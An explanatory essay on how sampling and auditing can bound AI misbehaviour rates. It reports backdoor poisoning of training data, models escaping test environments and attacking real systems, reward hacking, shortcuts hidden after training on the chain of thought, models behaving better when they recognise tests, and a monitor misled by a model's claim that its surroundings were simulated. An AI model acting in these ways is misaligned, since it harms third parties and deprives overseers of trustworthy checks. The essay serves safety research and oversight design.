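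However, the stored outputs go out of date as the model changes. If the model learns a new way to delete files that is missing from the collection, the estimate stays low while the real rate rises. The developer would have to periodically draw new outputs from an updated proposal, and keep running the ordinary deletion test on the model's own outputs in between.

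## Auditing samples of training data and transcripts

Developers also have to check records that already exist, such as the documents in a training set or the transcripts of past rollouts. There can be hundreds of millions of them, so a person or a careful judge can usually read only a sample. Importance sampling doesn't help much here, because it makes violations more common in new outputs and can't change how many bad records an archive contains. Financial auditors and factory inspectors have long had the same problem, and developers can use their methods to work out how large a sample needs to be.

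### How financial auditors sample

An auditor who checks a large company's accounts rarely examines every payment. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of listed companies, and its standard *AS 2315* covers sampling. Some audit tests look for deviations, which are records that break one of the company's own rules, such as a payment that no manager approved. The auditor first sets a tolerable rate, the highest deviation rate at which the auditor can still rely on the rule as planned. The PCAOB suggests 5% or less if the sample is the main evidence, and 10% or more if other tests also support the conclusion.

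The PCAOB's example of a good result for a tolerable rate of 5% is 60 records with no deviations. This agrees with the rule of three, since 3/60 is 5%. If the true rate were exactly 5%, a sample of 60 would have no deviations only 4.6% of the time. Two deviations in the sample may be too many, even though that is a rate of only 3.3%, because a company with a true rate of 5% would have two or fewer 42% of the time.

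The number of records in the company's files has little effect on the chance that a sample misses every violation, unless there are very few records. If 5% of records contain violations, a sample of 60 has a 4.6% chance of containing none when drawn from a million records, 4.2% from a thousand, and 0.9% from 100.

The PCAOB calls the chance of drawing a misleading sample "sampling risk", and everything else that can go wrong "nonsampling risk". A larger sample reduces only sampling risk, because an auditor can check every record and still overlook a false one, or use a test that can't reveal the problem. For example, asking customers to confirm the debts in a company's books won't reveal a debt that nobody entered.

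The PCAOB's rule for missing documents would also suit transcripts well. If an auditor can't check a selected record in any suitable way, it should ordinarily count as a deviation. A developer who draws 60 transcripts and finds three unreadable would be wrong to replace them with three others if the model's misbehaviour damaged the logs.

### Drawing from a finite set of records

The earlier formula for a clean record, (1 − q)^n, assumes an endless supply of outputs. An archive is finite, and each record drawn leaves fewer to draw from. If D of N records are bad and the auditor draws n of them at random, the chance that none of the n is bad is

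C(N − D, n) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This comes from the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement. When D is small compared with N, the result is close to

(1 − n/N)^D,

because each bad record has a chance of 1 − n/N of staying out of the sample. If five of 1,000 transcripts are bad and the developer reads 100, both formulas give a 59% chance of missing all five.

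The finite formula gives a tighter limit when the sample is a large share of the archive. If 500 transcripts from an archive of 1,000 are checked and all are clean, the rule of three gives an upper limit of six bad transcripts in the archive, while the finite formula gives four. If all 1,000 are checked and clean, the finite formula gives a limit of zero.

Auditors use discovery sampling for problems such as fraud, where a single case can change the whole audit. They choose a sample large enough to have a good chance of including at least one bad record if the archive contains D of them. Once they find one, they stop sampling and investigate more widely. The table gives the share of a large archive that they must check to have a 95% chance of finding at least one bad record.

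| Bad records in the archive (D) | Share to check |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Acceptance sampling is for faults that do little harm in small numbers. A factory checks n parts from a batch and accepts the batch if no more than c of them are defective. A developer that buys training tasks from a supplier could do the same to reject batches in which 5% of the tasks are broken. If it checked 60 tasks and allowed no broken ones, it would accept only 4.6% of such batches, but it would also reject 45% of batches in which 1% of the tasks are broken. If it checked 153 tasks and allowed up to three broken ones, it would accept 4.9% of the batches with 5% broken and reject only 7% of those with 1% broken.

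The PCAOB treats wrongful rejection as the less serious error in an audit, since it usually leads to extra checks that correct the mistake. After a wrongful acceptance, the auditor may have no reason to look again.

### A few poisoned documents in a large corpus

Someone who wants to sabotage a language model can put harmful documents where its developer is likely to collect training data. They may want to plant a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave whenever a prompt contains a certain trigger. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents, not their percentage of the training data. Earlier research had assumed that the attacker controlled a percentage of the data. In experiments on models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, trained on 6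 billion to 260 billion tokens, about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every size.

Suppose a corpus of 100 million documents contains 250 poisoned ones. A random sample of 10,000 has only about a 2.5% chance of including any of them. If all 10,000 are clean, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.03% on the share of poisoned documents. That bound still allows for 30,000 of them, 120 times as many as the attack needs.

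A 1% audit draws a million documents and has a 92% chance of including at least one poisoned document. The sample would contain two or three on average, but a reader who doesn't know the trigger may see nothing wrong with them. Reading the whole sample at one minute per document would take one person about eight years of full-time work. A program could read faster, but if it wrongly flagged one clean document in 1,000, the two or three poisoned ones would be among about 1,000 false alarms.

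Poisoned documents are harder to catch by sampling in a larger corpus. If poisoning required a fixed percentage of the data, say 0.1%, a random sample of 3,000 documents would have a 95% chance of including a poisoned one, whatever the size of the corpus. With a fixed number of 250 poisoned documents, the developer has to check 1.2% of the corpus for the same chance. That is about 70 million tokens for the smallest training set that Souly and colleagues used, and 3.1 billion for the largest.

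Reading random samples is therefore a poor defence against poisoning. It makes more sense to run an automatic filter on every document and have people read only what it flags. Random samples remain useful for finding common defects, such as broken formatting in 1% of the documents.

### Anthropic's search for runs that reached the internet

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched its own cybersecurity tests for similar cases. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began on July 23, reviewed 141,006 runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet, and identified three incidents by the next day. In each, a model had to find secret information on a fictional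 target's computers. The model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, and the model got into real organisations' systems.

This search missed some transcripts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that Anthropic relied on AI agents for the search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. In August, while collecting transcripts for the evaluation group METR, Anthropic found a set that the search had missed and that also involved internet access. These contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked real systems.

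Anthropic then searched a much larger set of about 481 million transcripts, including other kinds of evaluation, reinforcement-learning tasks and the logs of subagents, which are models that carry out part of a task for another model. A scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

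A random sample would almost certainly have been useless for this. If each incident is treated as one transcript, a 1% sample of the 481 million has about a 4% chance of including any of the four. A 95% chance takes about 53%, or some 254 million transcripts. To include all four with the same probability, Anthropic would have had to check nearly 99%. (One of the incidents actually consisted of four runs against the same company, which makes seven runs in total. Counting them separately raises the 4% to 7% and lowers the 53% to 35%.)

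Narrowing the search first improves the odds. Six of the seven runs were among the original 141,006 transcripts, so 10,000 random draws from that group would have had a 36% chance of including at least one. The same number of draws from all 481 million would have had a chance of about one in 7,000. But the narrower group didn't contain the fourth incident, so no sample from it, however large, could have found that incident.

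The PCAOB similarly warns that an auditor can't find missing sales by checking the sales in the company's books. It suggests starting from another source, such as shipping documents, and checking whether each shipment appears as a sale. A developer could likewise start from network logs, pick connections to outside computers, and trace each one to a transcript. This might have revealed the overlooked set earlier. Anthropic acknowledged in July that it and its testing partner could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

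### Checking what the first screen passed

Two-stage screening runs a quick check on every record and a more careful one on the records that the quick check flags. Its weak point is the records that the quick check doesn't flag, because nobody looks at them again. In Anthropic's search there were about 472 million of these, and they would have included any incident whose transcript had no recognisable web address.

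Finding all four known incidents again is only weak evidence that the search finds most incidents. A search that catches 47% of incidents would catch all four about 5% of the time. Anthropic also knew what these four looked like when it designed the search.

A developer can measure what the first stage misses by drawing a random sample of the records it passed and running the careful check on them. If the sample is 5% of the passed records and contains no bad ones, up to about 58 bad ones may remain at 95% confidence, because the chance of a 5% sample missing all 58 is 0.95^58, just above 0.05. The number is the same whether a million records passed or a billion. OpenAI has reported using a 5% sample in its monitoring.

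Whether 58 is acceptable depends on the violation. It would be an excellent result for mildly rude answers, but 58 undetected break-ins would be a disaster. Sampling 10% lowers the limit to 28, and sampling 1% raises it to 298.

If the sample contains bad records, the developer should scale up the count to estimate the total. In an example from the PCAOB, an auditor checks every twentieth item in a list of 1,000 and finds $3,000 of overstatements, which suggests about $60,000 in the whole list. Similarly, two bad transcripts in a 5% sample suggest about 40 in all, with a wide margin of error.

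With very large archives, even the random draw takes a lot of work to review. Five per cent of 472 million is almost 24 million transcripts, more than twice as many as the first scan flagged. A draw of 100,000 would take much less work, but even if it contained no bad transcripts, the rest of the archive could still include about 14,000. The developer would be more likely to find them with the same effort by drawing more heavily from the riskiest groups, such as cybersecurity tests.

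All these limits assume that the careful check recognises every bad record it sees. If it recognises only 70%, the limit for a 5% sample in which the check finds no bad records rises from 58 to 84. Missed records also tend to have something in common. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public site. When Anthropic later ran one of its monitors on the incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. The model had written that everything around it was simulated, which misled the monitor. With the model's written reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%.

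Removing the reasoning can also make a monitor miss a problem, though. In another incident, the monitor flagged nothing when given the actions alone, and caught the problem only when the transcript included the model's own description of the harm it had caused. A developer could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning, and investigate a transcript if either version is flagged.

### What developers disclose about their reviews

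Outsiders can calculate such limits only if developers publish how many records they checked and how they chose them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes a large search through the later stages of the model's training. Software summarised "a nontrivial fraction" of the model's behaviour in that period, and another Claude model scored every summary for worrying signs, such as a stated intention to hide information. Staff then spent several hours reading the transcripts this turned up and a small sample of others. They found cases in which the model said it was being tested, but no clear examples of unprompted deception or surprising harmful actions.

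The phrase "a nontrivial fraction" makes this result hard to interpret. Suppose the search was random and recognised every bad transcript it covered. If it covered half of the transcripts and found nothing, at most four bad ones probably remain, but if it covered only 1%, there could be as many as 298. A summary could also easily omit the one line that matters, such as a single deletion command in a rollout of several hundred steps.

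The card gives a more exact figure for the model's early use by Anthropic's own staff, when a monitor checked about 10% of the actions the model took in Claude Code. Any particular deletion command therefore had only about a 10% chance of being checked. If actions were sampled independently, a problem that occurred in 20 of them had an 88% chance of appearing in the sample at least once. Sampling by action is therefore better at finding persistent misbehaviour than single harmful commands.

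Newer disclosures aren't much more precise. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that it had automatically screened "a significant fraction" of the model's reinforcement-learning transcripts, and that experts had read "hundreds or thousands" of transcripts chosen in various ways. An unofficial summary, *Reward Hacking*, says several hundred thousand training transcripts were reviewed. If 300,000 transcripts were a random sample and all were clean, the violation rate would probably be below one in 100,000. But Anthropic found misbehaviour in training, and the number of transcripts reviewed doesn't show how much of it the summaries left out.

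External cybersecurity tests were checked less thoroughly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published after the July incidents, says that the company monitored some high-risk evaluations but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts, automatically and after the fact. The company has since added a program that blocks attempts to escape a test environment as they happen, which can prevent harm that an audit of old transcripts could only discover.

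The September incident report is a better example of how to publish a rate. Anthropic looked for training episodes in which a model justified reckless or dishonest acts by saying that its surroundings were simulated. It sampled episodes from groups of related tasks and weighted the results by the number of episodes in each group. It estimated that Claude Mythos 5 did this in about 0.025% of all training episodes, with the cases concentrated in certain tasks that involved operating a graphical interface.

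Sampling by group makes such concentrated behaviour much easier to find. If these tasks made up 1% of training and 2.5% of them showed the behaviour, the overall rate would again be 0.025%. A random sample of 1,000 episodes from all of training would have a 22% chance of including at least one example, while 1,000 episodes from this group would include about 25. The developer would multiply the 2.5% by the group's 1% share to get the overall rate.

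### A common fault that nobody checked for

Some serious faults are so common that even a very small sample can reveal them. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of bad intentions. Most developers try to keep this reasoning from affecting the reward, because a model that loses reward for what it writes there may learn to hide its plans.

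Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) disclosed that a technical error gave the code that calculates rewards access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's reinforcement-learning episodes. These came from office tasks, tasks that used a graphical interface, and a small set of science and mathematics tasks. The same error had already affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic doesn't know how much the error changed the models' reasoning, but thinks it may have affected their ability to keep secrets.

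Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that a simple audit would have caught the error (CoT is short for "chain of thought", the written reasoning). It suggested looking at 100 random examples of exactly what the reward code received. At a rate of 8%, about eight of them would show the fault, and the chance of drawing none is only 0.02%. Even 36 examples would give a 95% chance of finding it.

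The reader would have to know that the reasoning shouldn't be there, and Redwood makes this a condition of its claim. Someone checking only whether the rewards were correct could approve all eight faulty examples. Redwood suspects that unclear instructions may have contributed to the failure. It also guesses that many teams were building training tasks in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them for this mistake.

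The same audit would probably have missed an earlier, separate error that exposed Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. A hundred random examples would have had at most a 1% chance of including an affected sample, and reaching a 95% chance would have required at least 30,000 examples. Redwood Research suggests concentrating some audits on the parts of training that influence the final model most, such as the end.

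Both errors would be easier to find if the auditor sampled by task type. When the fault lies in the code for a task, every episode of that task may have it, so one example of each task is enough, however rare the task is. Redwood also proposes an automatic test that changes only the model's written reasoning and recalculates the reward. If the reward changes by more than its usual random variation, the reward code has access to the reasoning. The test needs no human reader, so a developer could run it on every task before training begins. Redwood estimates that a process to catch most such faults in advance would have taken one person a couple of weeks.

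In April 2026, Anthropic stopped changing its reinforcement-learning tasks for about a month, rebuilt the software behind them and reviewed the tasks again. It flagged more than 10% of them for faults, including rewards that a model could earn by cheating, and put them back only after fixing them. A random sample of 30 tasks would have had a 96% chance of including at least one flagged task. Anthropic also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from its automatic monitors as false alarms, which left the faulty tasks in training.

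## When tested behaviour differs from untested behaviour

A transcript in an archive doesn't change when an auditor picks it, so a random sample of transcripts resembles the rest of the archive. In most safety tests, however, the model writes its output in response to the test. The limits calculated in earlier sections therefore apply to real use only if the model breaks the rule as often there as it does in tests.

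### When more testing doesn't help

Suppose a model never deletes files without permission under test, but does so in 1% of outputs in ordinary use. The chance that n test outputs are all clean is (1 − 0)^n = 1, however large n is. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.1% after 3,000 clean test outputs, and one in a million after 3 million. Both limits are correct for outputs under test, but the rate in ordinary use is 10,000 times the lower limit. If users generate a million outputs a day, the model will delete files without permission about 10,000 times a day.

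Checking 300 outputs from ordinary use would have a 95% chance of revealing the problem. Checking the 3 million test outputs takes 10,000 times as much work and reveals nothing.

If a developer knew that the violation rate in ordinary use was at most r times the rate under test, they could raise the limit from 3/n to 3r/n. With r = 5, 3,000 clean checks would support a limit of 0.5%. But the developer can't determine r from test results alone, and in this example no value of r is large enough, because the rate under test is zero.

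### Test prompts and real prompts

The simplest reason tested and untested behaviour differ is that the prompts differ. The coding agent that made unrequested deletions in 24% of file-management runs made none in code-writing runs. Developers also make many tests unusually difficult or dangerous, so the violation rate on those tests is not meant to match the rate in ordinary use.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to test an unreleased model on realistic prompts. OpenAI picks random points in recent conversations with an older model and replaces the older model's answer with one from the unreleased model. A judge checks the new answers for known kinds of misbehaviour, and an automated audit looks for new kinds. After release, the same judge checks real conversations to show how accurate the forecast was.

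*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers finalised their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real rates. Across the releases they studied, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

When the real rate of some kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with seven for a set of prompts that had caused misbehaviour before. The simulation did less well against the guess that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the model before it. It was more accurate than that guess for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but not on average, partly because many rates had barely changed.

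The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the error came from differences between the simulated and real software around the model. Williams and colleagues calculated that with a perfect copy of that software, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

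OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure misbehaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. For new kinds of misbehaviour, the paper sets the detection threshold at about 0.003%, or one in 33,000. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million.

Agents are harder to simulate because each action depends on files, websites and other programs. Connecting an unreleased model to live systems could cause the damage the developer wants to prevent. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model imitate the responses of the agent's tools, using 120,000 coding rollouts from OpenAI staff. They gave the second model the original rollout, a copy of the code, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. Another model tried to tell real rollouts from simulated ones. It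 mistook the simulated rollout for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 11.6% when the second model had none of these resources. A developer could run the deletion test in such a simulation without risking anyone's files.

### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Williams and colleagues measured it in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked the model in a separate conversation whether a transcript came from a test, searched its written reasoning for statements that it was being tested for alignment, and searched that reasoning for any consideration of how it was being overseen.

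| Source of the transcripts | Labelled as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for hidden scheming | over 99.9% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |

Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. In its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported that the model often recognised alignment tests and then behaved unusually well. Its researchers investigated this with white-box methods, which examine a model's internal activations as well as its text. They found activations associated with recognising a test and suppressed them while the model worked. Misbehaviour increased in some tests, so some of the good results had depended on that recognition. But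 the increase was too small to explain all of the improvement over earlier Claude models. (The experiment can't give an exact share, because suppressing some of these activations may not remove all of the model's awareness.)

OpenAI and Apollo Research found a similar pattern when they trained two models not to act covertly. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure…* reports that covert behaviour fell from about 13% to 0.4%, and that recognising tests caused some reduction in it. In one test, Apollo Research asked OpenAI's o3 to grade a transcript of its own deliberate underperformance. The model sometimes answered honestly only because it had worked out that it was being tested. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* reports that Apollo cited Claude Opus 4.6's strong evaluation awareness as a reason it couldn't properly assess the model's alignment.

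Knowing it is being tested doesn't always make a model look safer than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was measuring changed its success rate substantially, with correct and incorrect descriptions having opposite effects. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong objective.

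A small experiment from the same month found a large effect in one new model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous writer peralice (2026) took a task that tempts models to cheat and added one line saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of runs, down from 34%. The rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. These results may not contradict Hsu and Arnesen, because the added line hints at what the test measures. They are tentative and come from a single task, but the drop for Fable 5.2 would make r about 5 in the formula above.

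A model can also do harm when it wrongly believes it is being tested. In the Anthropic incidents described earlier, models broke into real systems partly because they mistook them for simulations. A developer therefore can't assume that a model will behave worse in real use than in tests, or better, and has to measure both. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 3, 2026) describes combining fixed tests with deployment simulation, adversarial audits, and monitoring during training and internal use.

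### When training changes what a check can see

Using a check as a training signal can make that check less informative. Penalising flagged outputs reinforces any change that reduces flags, so the model may stop breaking the rule, or it may keep breaking it in ways the check doesn't detect.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts are ways of earning the reward without doing the task as intended. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

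*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes more details from Google's safety report. The 61% refers to how often hacking-related words appeared in the reasoning. Over the same period, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26%. In a comparable run where the scoring no longer had access to the reasoning, these words stayed about as common throughout, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall. This was a small run that wasn't part of any production model, and features of a solution are only indirect evidence of a shortcut.

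If shortcuts also increased by 26%, every 100 at the start would become 126 by the end. A judge that caught only the shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning would catch 89 of the first 100 and 80 of the later 126. The developer would see detected shortcuts fall by 10% while the actual number rose by 26%. Having the judge read every transcript would be as misleading as having it read a sample.

The case also shows why developers need to keep checking a judge against independent evidence. In this example, the judge recognises 89% of shortcuts at the start but only 64% by the end. A developer who kept correcting the count with the original 89% would estimate about 90 shortcuts at the end instead of 126.

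Google cited the run as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) had warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that the ability to monitor written reasoning may be fragile, and urged developers to consider how their decisions affect it. The errors that exposed Claude models' reasoning to the reward code also put that ability at risk.

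### What unpredictable selection achieves

Random, unannounced selection prevents a model or its developers from preparing only for the tests that will be run. Suppose a model would fail 100 of 1,000 tests, and the company can release it only if it passes a chosen set of 50. If the team knows which 50, it can pass by fixing only about five faults, leaving about 95. If someone draws the 50 at random after the team has finalized the weights, the chance that the draw misses all 100 faults is below 0.5%. To have even a 50% chance of passing, the team would have to reduce the faults to about 13.

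Randomly changing the tests during training gives the model less chance to overfit to a small, fixed set.

Sampling works best when the developer chooses which rollouts to check after the model has finished them. If the developer draws 5% of completed rollouts at random, the draw can't have influenced what the model did. The checked rollouts then represent the unchecked ones from the same period, and the sampling formulas apply to both.

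Choosing tests at random doesn't help if the model can recognise them whenever they run. If it recognises nearly all of the 1,000 tests, it will also recognise nearly all of any 50 drawn from them. Suppose the model identifies the situation as a test in 99% of test outputs, and deletes files in 1% of the outputs where it doesn't. The violation rate under test is then one in 10,000, and 3,000 test outputs have only a 26% chance of revealing a deletion. In ordinary use, where the model might mistake about 5% of conversations for tests, the violation rate is about 0.95%. Running the full suite at every step wouldn't remove the gap between these two rates.

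### Checks drawn from ordinary use

Defenders of sampling can reply that developers should draw checks from ordinary use and keep the results out of the reward. These checks don't use special prompts that a model could recognise as tests, and training doesn't directly reward the model for passing them. A modest sample then regains much of its value, as the 300 outputs in the first example show.

Test results that are kept out of the reward still influence the released model if the developer keeps changing the training until the tests find no violations. This influence is probably weaker than that of a reward, because it comes from a few decisions instead of thousands of updates.

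Checks on real use also can't begin until people are using the model, so the deletion test may find a violation only after someone has lost files. Deployment simulation can give an earlier warning, but it relies on conversations with an older model. People may use a more capable model differently, or give it new tools. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates typically varied more during one model's deployment than from one model to the next, although changes to the models' instructions may explain some of this.

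Developers also can't sample all ordinary use. In the main study, OpenAI included only ChatGPT users who had allowed it to use their data to improve models. It excluded temporary chats, business customers, conversations with attached files, and use through other companies' software. If the model behaves differently in those settings, the two-group problem occurs again on a smaller scale.

OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators usually have no access to private conversations. Williams and colleagues tested a public substitute, WildChat, a dataset of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on 100,000 of these conversations were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. This is accurate enough to give outsiders a rough idea of which failures are common, but the comparison covered only chat, not agents.

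Ordinary use also contains too few examples of the rarest violations, so developers still need tests that deliberately provoke them. These tests are often the easiest for a model to recognise.

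## Choosing which tests to run every time and which to sample

In the main example, the developer runs every test at 5% of steps. A test for unrequested deletions therefore gets the same share of the budget as a test for slightly rude answers, although a deletion does far more harm. A short calculation shows how much more often the deletion test should run.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose the developer runs test i at a share s_i of the training steps, and each run costs c_i. If a violation is present, one run catches it with probability h_i, so the mean detection delay is 1/(s_i h_i) steps. New violations of this kind start at a rate of λ_i per step, and each one does harm v_i for every step it goes undetected. The expected harm per step is then

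Σ λ_i v_i / (s_i h_i),

and the cost per step, Σ s_i c_i, has to stay within the budget.

At the best allocation, a little extra spending prevents the same amount of harm whichever test it goes to. Otherwise, the developer could gain by moving money between tests. Raising s_i slightly reduces the harm by λ_i v_i/(s_i² h_i) per unit of s_i and costs c_i per unit. The ratio of the two must therefore be the same for every test, which gives

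s_i ∝ √(λ_i v_i / (h_i c_i)).

If the formula gives a test a share above 100% of steps, the developer runs that test at every step and divides the rest of the budget among the other tests.

Because of the square root, a test that guards against 100 times the harm should run only ten times as often. The first extra runs shorten the delay a lot, and later ones shorten it less and less. It may seem odd that a test with a lower chance of detection, h_i, should run more often, but it needs more runs to find the same violation. (This stops making sense for a test so weak that it would find nothing in the whole training run. The developer should improve or drop it.)

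Suppose ten of the 1,000 tests detect violations that do 100 times as much harm as the rest, and the tests are otherwise alike. With 50 runs per step, the formula gives each of the ten serious tests a 46% chance of being run at each step, and each of the other 990 a 4.6% chance. At a violation rate of one in 1,000, the mean delay falls from 1,010 steps to 110 for a serious violation and rises to 1,100 for an ordinary one. Total expected harm falls by 40%.

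The developer has to guess λ and v, but moderate errors do little harm. The ten serious violations are actually 100 times worse, and the table shows what happens if the developer misjudges this figure.

| Developer's guess | Serious tests run at | Other tests run at | Extra harm compared with the best allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally harmful | 5% of steps | 5% of steps | 67% |
| 25 times worse | 24% | 4.8% | 4% |
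| 100 times worse | 46% | 4.6% | none |
| 10,000 times worse | 100% | 4.0% | 7% |

Overestimating the harm makes little difference to expected harm here because only ten tests are involved. If the developer instead labelled 500 tests as serious when only ten were, those 500 would each run at 9% of steps and the 500 labelled ordinary at 0.9%. Expected harm would be three times the minimum and almost twice that of equal sampling.

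Errors in λ have the same effect as errors in v, since the formula uses only their product. But λ is harder to guess for a violation that nobody has seen. Setting it to zero would mean never running the test. Even if the tests would have caught every such violation, finding none in five earlier training runs of 10,000 steps each only gives an upper limit on λ of 3/50,000 by the rule of three, or about 0.6 new violations per run.

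### When one violation is too many

The formula assumes that harm builds up gradually and stops when a test finds the problem, but some harm happens all at once. If an agent erases a company's only copy of its records, finding the fault a step later doesn't restore them.

Suppose the training rollouts run on real systems by mistake, as some of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests did. With 512 rollouts per step and a deletion rate of one in 1,000, the first real deletion comes after about two steps on average. The deletion test, run safely elsewhere on 20 outputs at every step, takes about 50 steps on average to find the fault. It has only about a 4% chance of finding it before a training rollout deletes something, or 0.2% if the developer runs the test at 5% of steps. Running the test more often barely reduces the harm, but a program that blocks unapproved deletions can prevent it.

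Entering a very large v in the formula doesn't solve this, because it only raises the test's share to 1, the maximum. The developer therefore has to separate violations that do limited harm per step from those that do irreversible harm at once, and apply the formula only to the first kind. Research on how machines learn from limited feedback depends on the same distinction.

### Learning from a few checks

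*Minimizing regret with label efficient prediction* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz, 2005) studies a learner that makes many decisions but can find out the right answer for only a few. Suppose a coding agent proposes 10,000 actions, and ten automatic judges vote on whether to allow or block each one. The developer follows one judge's vote each time. A human review shows whether the action was acceptable, and therefore which judges were right, but the developer can get only 500 reviews.

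The textbook *Prediction, Learning, and Games* gives a simple method for choosing among judges when humans review only some actions. Every judge starts with the same weight, and the developer picks one at random in proportion to the weights. There is then a 5% chance that a human reviews the action. After a review, the developer lowers the weight of every judge that was wrong. Dividing each observed loss by 0.05 makes up for the unreviewed actions, much like multiplying a sampled penalty by 1/s. In this example, one reviewed mistake cuts a judge's weight by about 9%.

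The measure of success is regret, meaning how many more mistakes the developer makes than the best single judge would have made. With N judges, T decisions and M reviews, the expected regret is at most

T√(2 ln N / M),

provided that the loss from each decision lies between 0 and 1. For the example, this is about 960 extra mistakes, compared with 215 if a human reviewed everything. Reviewing a twentieth as much makes the limit about 4.5 times as high, or √20. The average regret per decision depends on M and not on T, so 500 reviews would give the same average over a million decisions.

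No method can do much better in the worst case. Even with two options, some sequence of outcomes causes an expected regret of at least 0.14T/√M, or 63 mistakes here. Easier cases need fewer reviews. In *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts*, Castro, Hellström and van Erven (2023) found that if one option is better than the rest on average, the number of reviews can grow roughly with the square root of the number of decisions. In *On Adaptivity in Information-constrained Online Learning*, Mitra and Gopalan (2019) proved lower regret when the losses of the best option vary little over time.

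The guarantee holds even if the outcomes respond to the developer's earlier choices and reviews, but each outcome must be fixed before the coin toss. A model that can tell when a review is coming breaks this condition. Regret also compares the developer only with the best available judge, so if all ten judges allow the same forbidden deletion, the developer can have zero regret and still lose the files.

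The assumption that losses are bounded matters most. Suppose the worst mistake is 10,000 times as bad as an ordinary one. The developer can rescale all the losses to fit between 0 and 1, but in the original units, the limit grows from 960 ordinary mistakes to the equivalent of 9.6 million, which is enough to allow 960 of the worst mistakes.

### Low stakes and catastrophes

*Low stakes alignment*, by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, applies this kind of reasoning to advanced AI. It considers situations in which any small number of decisions matters little, so only average behaviour over a long period counts. The system may behave badly for a while after conditions change, but its developers keep retraining it on new data, and it improves before the damage becomes serious.

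Let ρ be the largest loss a single decision can cause, and k the number of decisions the system makes before training incorporates new data. Over T decisions, the goal is to lose at most about ρk√T more than a well-behaved system would. If ρ is 1 and k is 100, this limit is about 100,000 for a million decisions, or 10% of the maximum possible loss. For 100 million decisions, it is 1% of the maximum. But if one decision can cause a loss of 10,000, the limit for 100 million decisions is 10 billion, which is too high to be reassuring. Sampling safety tests has a similar effect to raising k, because training can't correct a violation that no test has found.

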